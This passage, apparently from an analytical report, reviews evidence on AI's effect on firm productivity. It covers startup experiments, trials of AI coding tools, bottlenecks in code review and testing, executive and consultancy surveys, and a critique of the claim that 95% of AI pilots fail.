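|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more (2.7 more per firm) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Gained paying customers | 18% more likely (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
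| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labour | no change |

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one participant that used AI to classify work, check it for compliance and price its bids. The participant went from no revenue to $40,000 without hiring technical staff. Koning co-directs a lab at the institute.

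This is the best evidence that knowing how to organise work around AI helps firms beyond having the tools. The revenue figure is the least certain part. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and a few firms can raise an average a lot when most earn little. Suppose 250 control firms earned $2,000 each, or $500,000 in total. If 250 treated firms earned the same, except that 11 of them each earned an extra $40,000, the treated group's total would be $940,000, almost 1.9 times as much, with no gain at the other 239. The blogger thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, points to a chart in the full paper that puts the share of firms with any revenue at 48.1% in the control group and 46.6% in the treated group. If those are final figures, the workshops didn't help more firms start earning, which is hard to reconcile with the extra paying customers.

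Kim and her co-authors also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because it is the same total gain divided among the 2.7 extra uses (1.26^2.7 is about 1.9). The estimate also assumes that the workshops affected revenue only by adding uses, although they could equally have led founders to choose better uses or to be more ambitious.

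It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reorganising. Under the registered plan, the workshops would encourage founders to apply AI across the firm and rethink how it produced things, but also to build AI into their products. A startup that sold more after adding an AI feature improved its product, which is different from rebuilding its workflow. thinkingaides complains that one of the paper's main categories of AI use mixes the two.

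The founders reported their own progress in weekly surveys, and those who had spent weeks hearing about uses for AI may have been quicker to list them. Two reviewers independently checked every reported use. This would catch invented or repeated entries, but not differences in how carefully founders looked for uses to report. The capital and labour figures are what founders expected to need, not what they raised or whom they hired.

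Finally, the control firms had AI too. The experiment measures what the examples added, so it can't show that the tools alone returned little.

### From startups to established firms

Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, warns against treating these results as a forecast for established businesses, and the paper acknowledges that its findings may not carry over. Some of them may still apply, because the workshops helped technical and non-technical founders about equally, which suggests that what founders lacked was knowledge of what to do with AI. Managers at an old insurer probably lack that knowledge too, and they have many more processes where AI could be useful.

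The startups had no existing structure to dismantle. Buteau says founders can rearrange a small company "over a weekend". Reorganising cost them almost nothing, so the experiment measured the benefit and almost none of the cost. In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 employees, the cost determined whether reorganising paid off in its second year or took three years. Doubling revenue is also much easier for a company earning $2,000 than for one earning $100 million.

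Older firms also seem to handle the change worse. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to study American manufacturers, using data from 2017 and 2021. Industrial AI lowered productivity and profitability at first, especially in older businesses, and it increased stocks of half-finished goods, as at MacroMed. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers said older firms struggled to keep up basic practices such as monitoring production targets. These technologies predate ChatGPT, and firms chose whether to adopt them, so an office that adopts a chatbot today may not see losses of the same size. The difference between older and younger firms is harder to dismiss, because it is what we would expect if old routines get in the way.

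An established firm could run its own experiment fairly cheaply. A bank with 300 branches could hold the workshops in 150 chosen at random and let the managers there change their own procedures. After a year, it would know more about its own case than it could learn from the startup experiment, though only about changes that a branch can make without head office.

### Time, scale and rivals

None of these randomised trials of generative AI in workplaces lasted longer than about a year, and many lasted days. Over a longer period, a firm's gains could grow as staff learn, or stop once it has used up the obvious ideas. The startup researchers registered survival six months after the programme as a main outcome, but their working paper dates from March 2026, before that point. Trials of agents are at an earlier stage. *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance*, a registered trial, gives some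 founder teams unlimited access to agents and others limited access during a two-day hackathon, which is long enough to build a prototype but too short to measure a return.

No one has randomised the kind of restructuring that Dorsey carried out at Block. Few boards would let random assignment decide whether they cut half their staff, and a trial would need hundreds of boards. Suppose restructuring raises a large firm's revenue by 5%, and revenue growth varies between firms for other reasons with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A standard rule of thumb then gives 16 × (20/5)² = 256 firms in each group, or 512 large companies in total, about as many as there were startups in the INSEAD experiment.

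The other difficulty is that an experiment compares firms that have a new method with firms that don't, at a time when most of their competitors don't have it either. Once everyone has copied the method, competition may pass the gain on to customers as lower prices, leaving a firm that reorganised no richer than before. The firm might still have had to reorganise, because one that refused to copy the method would then be selling at a loss. A ten-week trial can't show whether this will happen or whether slower firms will carry on comfortably.

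Barwick and colleagues looked at whole product categories on the Chinese platform, as well as single sellers, and concluded that AI enlarged the market instead of just moving sales from sellers who didn't use it to sellers who did. In categories where buyers and sellers had the most trouble finding each other, existing firms sold more and new firms entered. But these sales were all on one platform, and some of the extra orders might otherwise have gone to shops outside it.

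## Software teams: more code, and how much more product

Most of the experiments so far measured one worker, one task or a few months of sales. Researchers can study software teams over a longer period because developers took up AI early. Developers' tools also record nearly every step between writing code and publishing a product, so researchers can check whether firms become more productive when individual developers work faster.

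A developer saves each batch of code edits as a *commit*. When a feature or repair is ready, the developer opens a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to check the change before it goes into the product. Once a reviewer approves, someone merges the change, and the team later packages the merged changes into a *release* that people can install. If a change causes trouble, the team may *revert* (undo) it. Researchers can count something at each step, but each count is an incomplete measure of the team's work.

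| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | AI often writes more lines to do the same job |
| Pull requests | Size, difficulty and whether anyone wanted the change |
| Reverts | Faults that staff patch without undoing the change, or haven't noticed yet |
| Releases | How much better each version is, and products that teams update continuously |
| Downloads and ratings | Software for businesses or in-house use, and how much each user benefits |

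### Trials of AI coding tools

In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company each gave a randomly chosen group of developers GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) pooled the results in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests a week, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained the most.

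METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found instead in early 2025 that AI slowed experienced developers down. It let 16 developers of open-source software (whose code anyone may read and improve) use AI on a random selection of their own tasks. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, according to a later update (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher.

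METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and the new recruits 4% faster, but neither result ruled out a gain of zero. METR considers these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided any task that would take AI two hours but 20 by hand. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and the true gain was probably larger.

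METR has since had an AI model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR (2026) treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the gain is less than a week's work if the dashboard wasn't worth a week. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains.

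The newest trial avoids the recruitment problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot can't show how much either model adds over working by hand, but the 1.8-fold speed difference between them suggests that the 2025 slowdown is weak evidence about current tools.

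### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, using company records of 196,212 pull requests and of when and how much each developer used AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the paper treats its results as an upper bound for the industry.

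The company hit its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers at the company whose use of AI had not changed. They estimated a 1.46-fold increase, of which about 12% came when a developer started using AI and the rest built up with use. The remaining increase reached all developers at once. Some of it may also be due to AI, for example through better models or automated reviewers, so AI's total effect is between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

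Even the lower figure depends on the method. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither could rule out zero at the usual confidence level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but that may be because the most productive people use AI more.

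There is little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces, as a public target can encourage people to do. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers worked only about one more day a month. Pull requests for new features rose 2.1 times and those for bug fixes 2.6 times, though some of the fixes may have repaired faults that AI had introduced. He and colleagues had no measure of whether customers valued the features.

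Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The difference matters for established firms because they have a lot of old code. The old and new projects belonged to the same company and had the same tools and leadership, so reorganising would not obviously close the gap. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of it.

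Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. At the April rate, the tool costs about $10,300 a year per developer. If an engineer costs the company $200,000 a year, the tool adds about 5%, so a 46% rise in pull requests would cover that cost even if only a ninth of the extra work had real value. This estimate excludes a second tool and the time colleagues spent on review.

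### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked later stages of the work for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They distinguished three kinds of tool, which were autocomplete (like the early Copilot), agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the changes about five to seven months after adoption.

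| Outcome | Autocomplete only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | about +1,600% |
| Commits | +36% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +30% |

People often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which would inflate these numbers. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, but this was far below the rise after AI agents. The release figure is the least reliable because it covers only developers who were already publishing releases, and it counts nothing for agents that work alone, since they cannot publish releases themselves.

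Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Its main parameter, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other. Their best fit to the autocomplete data is 0.25, which is close to zero. With their parameters, tripling the amount of code raises releases by about 9%, and even unlimited free code would raise them by only about 9%. This bottleneck is stricter than the one in the earlier ten-week example. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, so by this model they must also have helped with the later stages.

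### Where the gain goes

At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold and reviewers 1.5-fold. The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that still got a person's comments moved no faster than before, and AI-written ones took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to merging.

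Other companies show the same strain. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that each developer at Meta submitted 51% more changes a month and each change contained 106% more lines, which is roughly three times as much code to check. Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking developers' work, compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers. In the high-use periods, median review time was more than five times as long and 31% more pull requests were merged without review, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Chen and Stratton have the largest data set, covering 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reads their results as support for the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

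**Testing.** Teams run automatic checks to see whether new code works with the rest of the software. An article published by O'Reilly puts the success rate of these checks at 70.8%, a five-year low. A person or an agent has to find out why the others failed.

**Deciding what to build.** Engineers' time used to be expensive, so managers had to choose what to build. Harjot Gill, who runs the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, that this constraint has gone and review is the only check left. Gill sells review software, but METR's gap between speed and value is consistent with his claim. Kwa gives examples from METR itself, where people have diagrammed every dependency between a project's tasks and redone a project's whole statistical method for a single check.

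**Demand.** New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, though they had already been falling. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more attention to give. If attention is the limit, reorganising the engineering department would not help. However, app store data leaves out most business software, such as tools a bank writes for its own staff.

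### Whether agents will remove these limits

Developers increasingly use agents to review and test code as well as write it, so these bottlenecks could be temporary. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of reverts stayed steady with automated review, and delays that had built up in 2025 eased in early 2026. Zed, which makes a code editor, has turned off pull requests for one of its tools, Delta. Developers instead check changes inside their conversations with agents, and by mid-September 33 people had made 570 changes this way, which a count of pull requests would miss.

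Anthropic's AI models are a finished product, and there is evidence on how fast their quality is improving. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the speed-up. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the tests used, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

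Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that this would multiply research output by about 2.8, the square root of 8, if coding took half of a researcher's time and code and other work can partly replace each other. The multiplier falls to about 2 if AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same job and AI helps less with the most important code. Kwa also points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would not produce more than twice as much code, however fast coding became. This reasoning assumes that people spend their time where it is most useful, unlike the medical-device staff who padded their AI queries to meet a quota. Kwa's colleagues at METR don't all agree with the estimate.

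The evidence on AI review is less encouraging. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, and those who used AI to review code did not find it easier to keep up with pull requests. Overloaded teams may turn to AI review first, which could hide a benefit. Kerner reports that in a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% said their organisations let agents review code the same agents had written, but only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones. Steady reverts are weak reassurance, because a fault that nobody looks for can stay in a product for a long time.

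How long the limits last also depends on what drives the gains. Among the earliest users of Anthropic's coding agent, Demirer and colleagues saw output jump after the company released a better model, which suggests that a slow firm could wait and still benefit. A study by He and colleagues found that gains rose with how much developers had used AI and that users gained nothing extra after any new model, which favours starting early. But by the time those models came out, so few of the developers in that study still worked without AI that it could have missed a sizeable effect.

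Better agents will probably shorten review and testing. They do less about weak demand, and by making code quicker to write they make it easier to build things nobody needs. The developers Murphy-Hill surveyed found it most useful to give reviewers proper time and support, check changes more before they reach reviewers, and reserve human attention for the most important questions, such as design. An established firm can do all of this without removing a layer of management.

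## What executives report

Software is a small part of what most companies do, and few other departments record their work in such detail, so researchers mostly ask executives whether AI has benefited the whole firm. Their answers differ widely. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (October 2026) reported that 80% of leaders at American companies saw a positive return on their AI spending. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, conducted around the start of the year, in which 89% said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity. Both groups could have answered honestly, because they worked at different kinds of firm and were asked different questions.

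### How many firms use AI

The largest survey, run by the US Census Bureau, contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau started asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. Most of that increase came from the new wording, so the two series can't be read as one continuous trend. Under the new wording, the rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

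Most American businesses are small, so the national rate mainly describes small businesses. Larger ones use AI much more, according to Willison's averages of the six latest surveys up to October 2026:

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |

Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The Census Bureau was reporting about 18% that same winter. Firm size can't explain all of the gap, since even American firms with 250 or more employees had reached only 40.7% nearly a year later.

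Much of the rest probably comes from how the question was asked. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies and counted a firm as a user if it ticked any of them. The list included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a factory with one robot could qualify without generative AI. Only 41% of firms used language models to generate text. A list can also remind executives of uses, such as the marketing team's chatbot subscription, that they might not recall when asked a general question about AI in the past two weeks.

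Older firms were less likely to use AI, but firm age was not among the most reliable predictors of AI use when Yotzov and colleagues compared British firms on many characteristics at once. The most reliable were productivity, size, pay and the average age of the directors. An old company with younger directors may therefore be no slower than a new one, at least in starting to use AI.

The executives in the survey, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

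### What the central-bank surveys found

Yotzov and colleagues worked with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia, which already ran regular surveys of executives. In the American and British surveys, staff recruit people by telephone, confirm who they are and do not pay them. These precautions matter because up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups can be impostors, according to research that Yotzov and colleagues cite.

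Yotzov and colleagues asked each executive how AI had affected the firm's sales per employee, a measure of productivity, over the past three years. The five possible answers ranged from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. Of the executives, 89% reported no effect on productivity and more than 90% reported none on employment. Counting effects of up to 5% as 2.5% and larger ones as 7.5%, Yotzov and colleagues estimate that AI raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over the three years.

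The 89% figure overstates how often AI disappointed its users, because nearly a third of the firms didn't use it. If every firm that reported an effect was a user, only about 16% of users saw one (11 out of 69). Some of the others probably had gains too small for an executive to notice. In the less successful version of the earlier 1,000-employee example, output per worker rose by only about 1%. Sales per employee at most firms change by more than that every year because of prices, customers and the weather, so an executive could reasonably report no impact.

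Yotzov and colleagues defend their data by showing that executives on these panels forecast their own sales and headcount fairly accurately a year ahead. This is good evidence that the executives know their firms, but weaker evidence that they can separate AI's effect from everything else, because nobody can check their estimates of that effect against a later figure.

The same executives expected much larger effects over the next three years, forecasting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives forecast the largest productivity gain, 2.3%, while German and Australian executives forecast 0.9%. British firms that expected to employ fewer people thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less. About 3,000 American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%,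 according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

There is some reason to discount these forecasts. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had, but 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. Tabarrok reports that in Census Bureau results from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

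Even at face value, the forecasts are modest. A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percent a year, and 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity. Dorsey, by contrast, predicted that most companies would make changes like Block's within a year. The executives may be right, or they may be missing the change in the way Henderson and Clark described. Surveys of existing firms can't settle this, because they leave out companies that haven't opened yet and might take those firms' customers.

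### Perceived gains and implied gains

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked about productivity in two ways. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue.

Each executive estimated how much AI had changed output per worker, which is the *perceived* gain. Each also separately estimated how much AI had changed the firm's revenue and its headcount. The *implied* gain is the percentage change in revenue minus the percentage change in headcount. If an executive thinks AI raised revenue by 1% and cut headcount by 0.5%, the implied gain in revenue per worker is 1.5%.

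| AI's effect on labour productivity | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and headcount | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The perceived figures come from the March version of the paper and the implied ones from the May revision. In 2025 the perceived gain was three times the implied one, and larger in every sector. Finance and high-skill services, such as professional and technical firms, had the largest implied gains, at around 0.8%. According to the March version, the implied gain was roughly 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. For 2026, executives in finance and high-skill services expected gains of more than 2%.

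Baslandze and colleagues think the gap is mostly a delay, and that revenue will catch up as firms learn to use the technology. They point out that the perceived gains for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in all four sectors. But the 2026 figures were forecasts by the same executives, so the match shows only that the executives expected revenue to catch up.

There are other explanations. Saved time may not increase sales, as when a finance team closes its books two days earlier. Quality may improve without raising the price. People also overestimate what AI does for them, as developers in METR's early-2025 study did. The survey's answer categories were coarse, with the smallest increase being 1% to 5%, but Baslandze and colleagues got similar results when they assigned different values to the categories.

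Both figures rest on what executives report, not on company accounts, and executives could be wrong about either. The implied gain is smaller partly because it is harder to credit AI with a rise in revenue than with a vague rise in output.

Small gains can still be worthwhile because most of these firms spend little on AI. Small firms planned to spend a median of $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and firms with 500 or more employees planned $258, compared with $2,000 in the earlier example. A firm with the sample's median revenue and headcount sells about $390,000 per employee. If AI adds the expected 1.8%, that is about $7,000 in extra sales per employee, and the firm would cover the $357 by keeping about five cents of each extra dollar after other costs. This rough calculation relies on a forecast and leaves out the time staff spend learning the tools, but it suggests that a typical small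 firm can get a return from AI subscriptions without reorganising.

More than 40% of firms had not invested in AI in 2025. Of those firms, 42% told Baslandze and colleagues that the technology was too immature, and 36% said their staff were not trained to use it. Of these two problems, a firm could fix only the lack of training by changing itself.

Baslandze and colleagues also asked firms why they had invested in AI, then compared the implied gains of about 350 of them, holding sector and other motives constant. Firms that rated developing or improving products as very important had implied gains 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 and expected gains 1.2 points higher in 2026. For firms that gave the same rating to reaching or serving customers better, the differences were 0.8 and 1.1 points. For reducing labour costs, the differences were too small to distinguish from zero, although this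 motive mattered somewhat more among large firms. Improving production efficiency was not linked to higher gains in 2025 but was linked to higher expected gains in 2026.

This is weak evidence against restructuring that consists mainly of cutting staff. The measure is revenue per worker, which favours firms trying to raise revenue, and the motives and sectors together explain only 6% of the variation between firms in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also suspect that cost cutting and staff training pay off more slowly because they require deeper changes.

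### Why consultancies get happier answers

McKinsey's survey shows the same gap between individuals and firms on a larger scale. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online in May and June 2026. Among those who used AI in their work, 80% said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's EBIT. The EBIT figure hardly changed from 2025, although the share of organisations using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44%. About 20% said their organisations had limited their use of AI because of its running costs.

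In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build the function itself with AI coding tools. The result bears on the threat to established firms, and it means the AlixPartners client that replaced a software subscription in this way is not unusual.

Other consultancies ask broader questions and get higher numbers. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reports that 76% of senior leaders thought AI was delivering meaningful business value. In Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), 81% of companies reported faster decisions and execution, but the release's title also mentions "uneven value". Hale's *'The progress is real'* (2026) summarised this as some firms finally seeing a return without knowing what works. Earlier in the year, more than half of the chief executives in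 a PwC survey reported no financial benefit, according to Computing's *AI yet to deliver promised profits for most firms, Deloitte finds*.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives, four countries | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 11% saw an effect on sales per employee |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US financial executives | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 0.6% implied productivity gain in 2025 |
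| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people of all ranks, 97 countries | May–June 2026 | 37% saw some gain in EBIT |
| KPMG | 2,145 senior leaders, 20 countries and territories | Second quarter of 2026 | 76% saw meaningful value |
| Wharton and GBK Collective | 1,416 US leaders and employees | Published Oct 2026 | 80% of leaders saw a positive return |

The consultancies hear mostly from bigger companies. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, not by the number of firms. The 2025 edition of the Wharton survey covered only companies with more than 1,000 employees and at least $50 million in revenue, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The Census figures show that large companies use AI more, so more of them have something to report.

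The questions also measure different things. A company that stops paying an outside agency to write its advertisements raises its EBIT without changing its sales per employee, so its executives could truthfully say yes to McKinsey and no to the central banks. Questions about "value" or a "positive return" let respondents choose their own measure, so the hypothetical firm that saved 3% of its hours but lost money could easily be among KPMG's 76%.

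Leaders are often assessing spending they approved. In the Wharton survey, 73% of leaders said AI had changed workflows significantly, compared with 58% of entry- and mid-level employees. Leaders were also more likely to say staff received adequate AI training (78% against 56%). KPMG's figure rose by 12 percentage points in a single quarter. Returns at thousands of companies are unlikely to have improved that quickly, so the rise may reflect executives' mood or a change in who answered.

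Consultancies sell AI advice, so they have a reason to publish favourable results. McKinsey's flat 37% is not favourable, but a disappointing number can also attract clients if it comes with a remedy. How the consultancies explain their numbers is probably a bigger concern than whether they invented them.

### High performers and redesigned workflows

McKinsey attributes companies' success with AI to changes in how they work. Tinkoff and colleagues call a respondent's organisation a high performer if the respondent attributes at least 5% of its EBIT to AI and describes the value as significant. About 6% qualified, the same share as in 2025. Nearly three quarters of respondents at high performers said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Of the survey results, this one most directly supports the case for restructuring.

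McKinsey reports what share of high performers had redesigned their workflows, but an executive deciding whether to do so needs to know what share of redesigners became high performers. The published numbers allow a rough estimate. About 68 of the 92 high performers had redesigned their workflows, as had a quarter of the 1,429 others, or about 357. Of the roughly 425 respondents whose organisations had redesigned, about 16% were therefore high performers, compared with about 2% of those whose organisations had not. About five in six redesigners still fell short of McKinsey's standard.

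The difference between 16% and 2% may not come from the redesign. The same person reported both the redesign and the success, and someone enthusiastic about AI is likely to see more of both. That person might also be a junior employee who knows little about the company's profits, since McKinsey surveyed all ranks. Companies with early gains may redesign afterwards because they have the money and confidence to do so. High performers also spend more on AI, have more committed leaders and measure results more often, so the survey can't isolate the effect of any one practice.

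The pattern can easily arise even if redesigning workflows has no effect on performance. Suppose 150 of a survey's 1,500 respondents work at unusually well-run companies. Of these, 85% have redesigned their workflows and half are high performers, with no link between the two. Of the other 1,350, 22% have redesigned their workflows and 1% are high performers, again with no link. In the combined results, about 75% of high performers and 25% of everyone else have redesigned their workflows, which is almost exactly what McKinsey found.

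Redesigning work around AI probably has some effect, given the INSEAD experiment's findings on startups that studied how others organised their work, but the McKinsey figures don't show how large it is. Following the same companies over time would help show whether those that redesigned in 2025 became high performers in 2026. McKinsey has 552 people who answered in both years, but if 6% were high performers, that would be only about 33 people, too few to learn much from.

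The Wharton survey has similar correlations. Strong returns were more common at companies with a chief AI officer than at those that gave the job to an existing executive (58% against 24%), and at companies with one approved AI platform than at those still experimenting (50% against 9%). A company that has already found a profitable use for AI is more likely to appoint someone to run it and settle on a platform, so the returns may well have come before the appointment and the choice of platform.

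The surveys are more consistent on what successful companies use AI for. In the Wharton survey, 35% of departments that measured AI by growth reported strong returns, against 13% of those that measured only efficiency. McKinsey's high performers more often pursued growth or innovation as well as efficiency, and Baslandze and colleagues found the same among finance chiefs. These are self-reports, but they come from three different samples, and one of the surveys was run by researchers who don't sell consulting. Companies don't necessarily have to reorganise to sell more with AI, as the online retailer's chatbot showed.

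### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Probably the best-known number about returns on AI comes from a much smaller study, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). It is a report from NANDA, an MIT project that builds infrastructure for AI agents. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported its finding that about 5% of AI pilot programmes achieved "rapid revenue acceleration" and that the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit. The study's summary states flatly that 95% of organisations are "getting zero return".

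The underlying data say something narrower. Challapally and colleagues separated general chatbots such as ChatGPT from tools built or bought for a specific task. For the task-specific tools, 60% of organisations had investigated one, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% is everyone else:

| Task-specific AI tools | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Never investigated one | 40% |
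| Investigated but ran no pilot | 40% |
| Ran a pilot without success so far | 15% |
| Successfully implemented one | 5% |

Four fifths of the organisations had not run a pilot, so they cannot be counted as failures. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded. For general chatbots, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had implemented one, a success rate of about 80%.

A tool also did not have to raise revenue to count as "successfully implemented". Challapally and colleagues counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity, profit or both. A tool that fell short of this could still have paid for itself. They measured results six months after a pilot, but large companies took nine months or more to get from pilot to full use, so some of the failures were probably unfinished projects. They acknowledge that the short window may understate success.

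The sample was also small. Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune reported different numbers, 150 interviews and 350 employees surveyed. The report doesn't give the number of organisations the 5% is based on. If it was the 52, 5% is about three organisations, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%. Challapally and colleagues call the figures only "directionally accurate". Two months after the headline, three in four large companies in the 2025 survey by Wharton and GBK Collective reported positive returns on generative AI, though that survey asked a looser question and its respondents were more favourable to AI.

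Challapally and colleagues mainly blamed the 95% on tools that didn't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work, and they recommended buying ones that do. They named NANDA, their own project, among the frameworks that would make such tools possible. People often cite the 95% as evidence that AI fails in companies that don't reorganise. Challapally and colleagues called organisational design the dominant barrier in one passage, but they meant that line managers, rather than a central laboratory, should choose and run AI projects.

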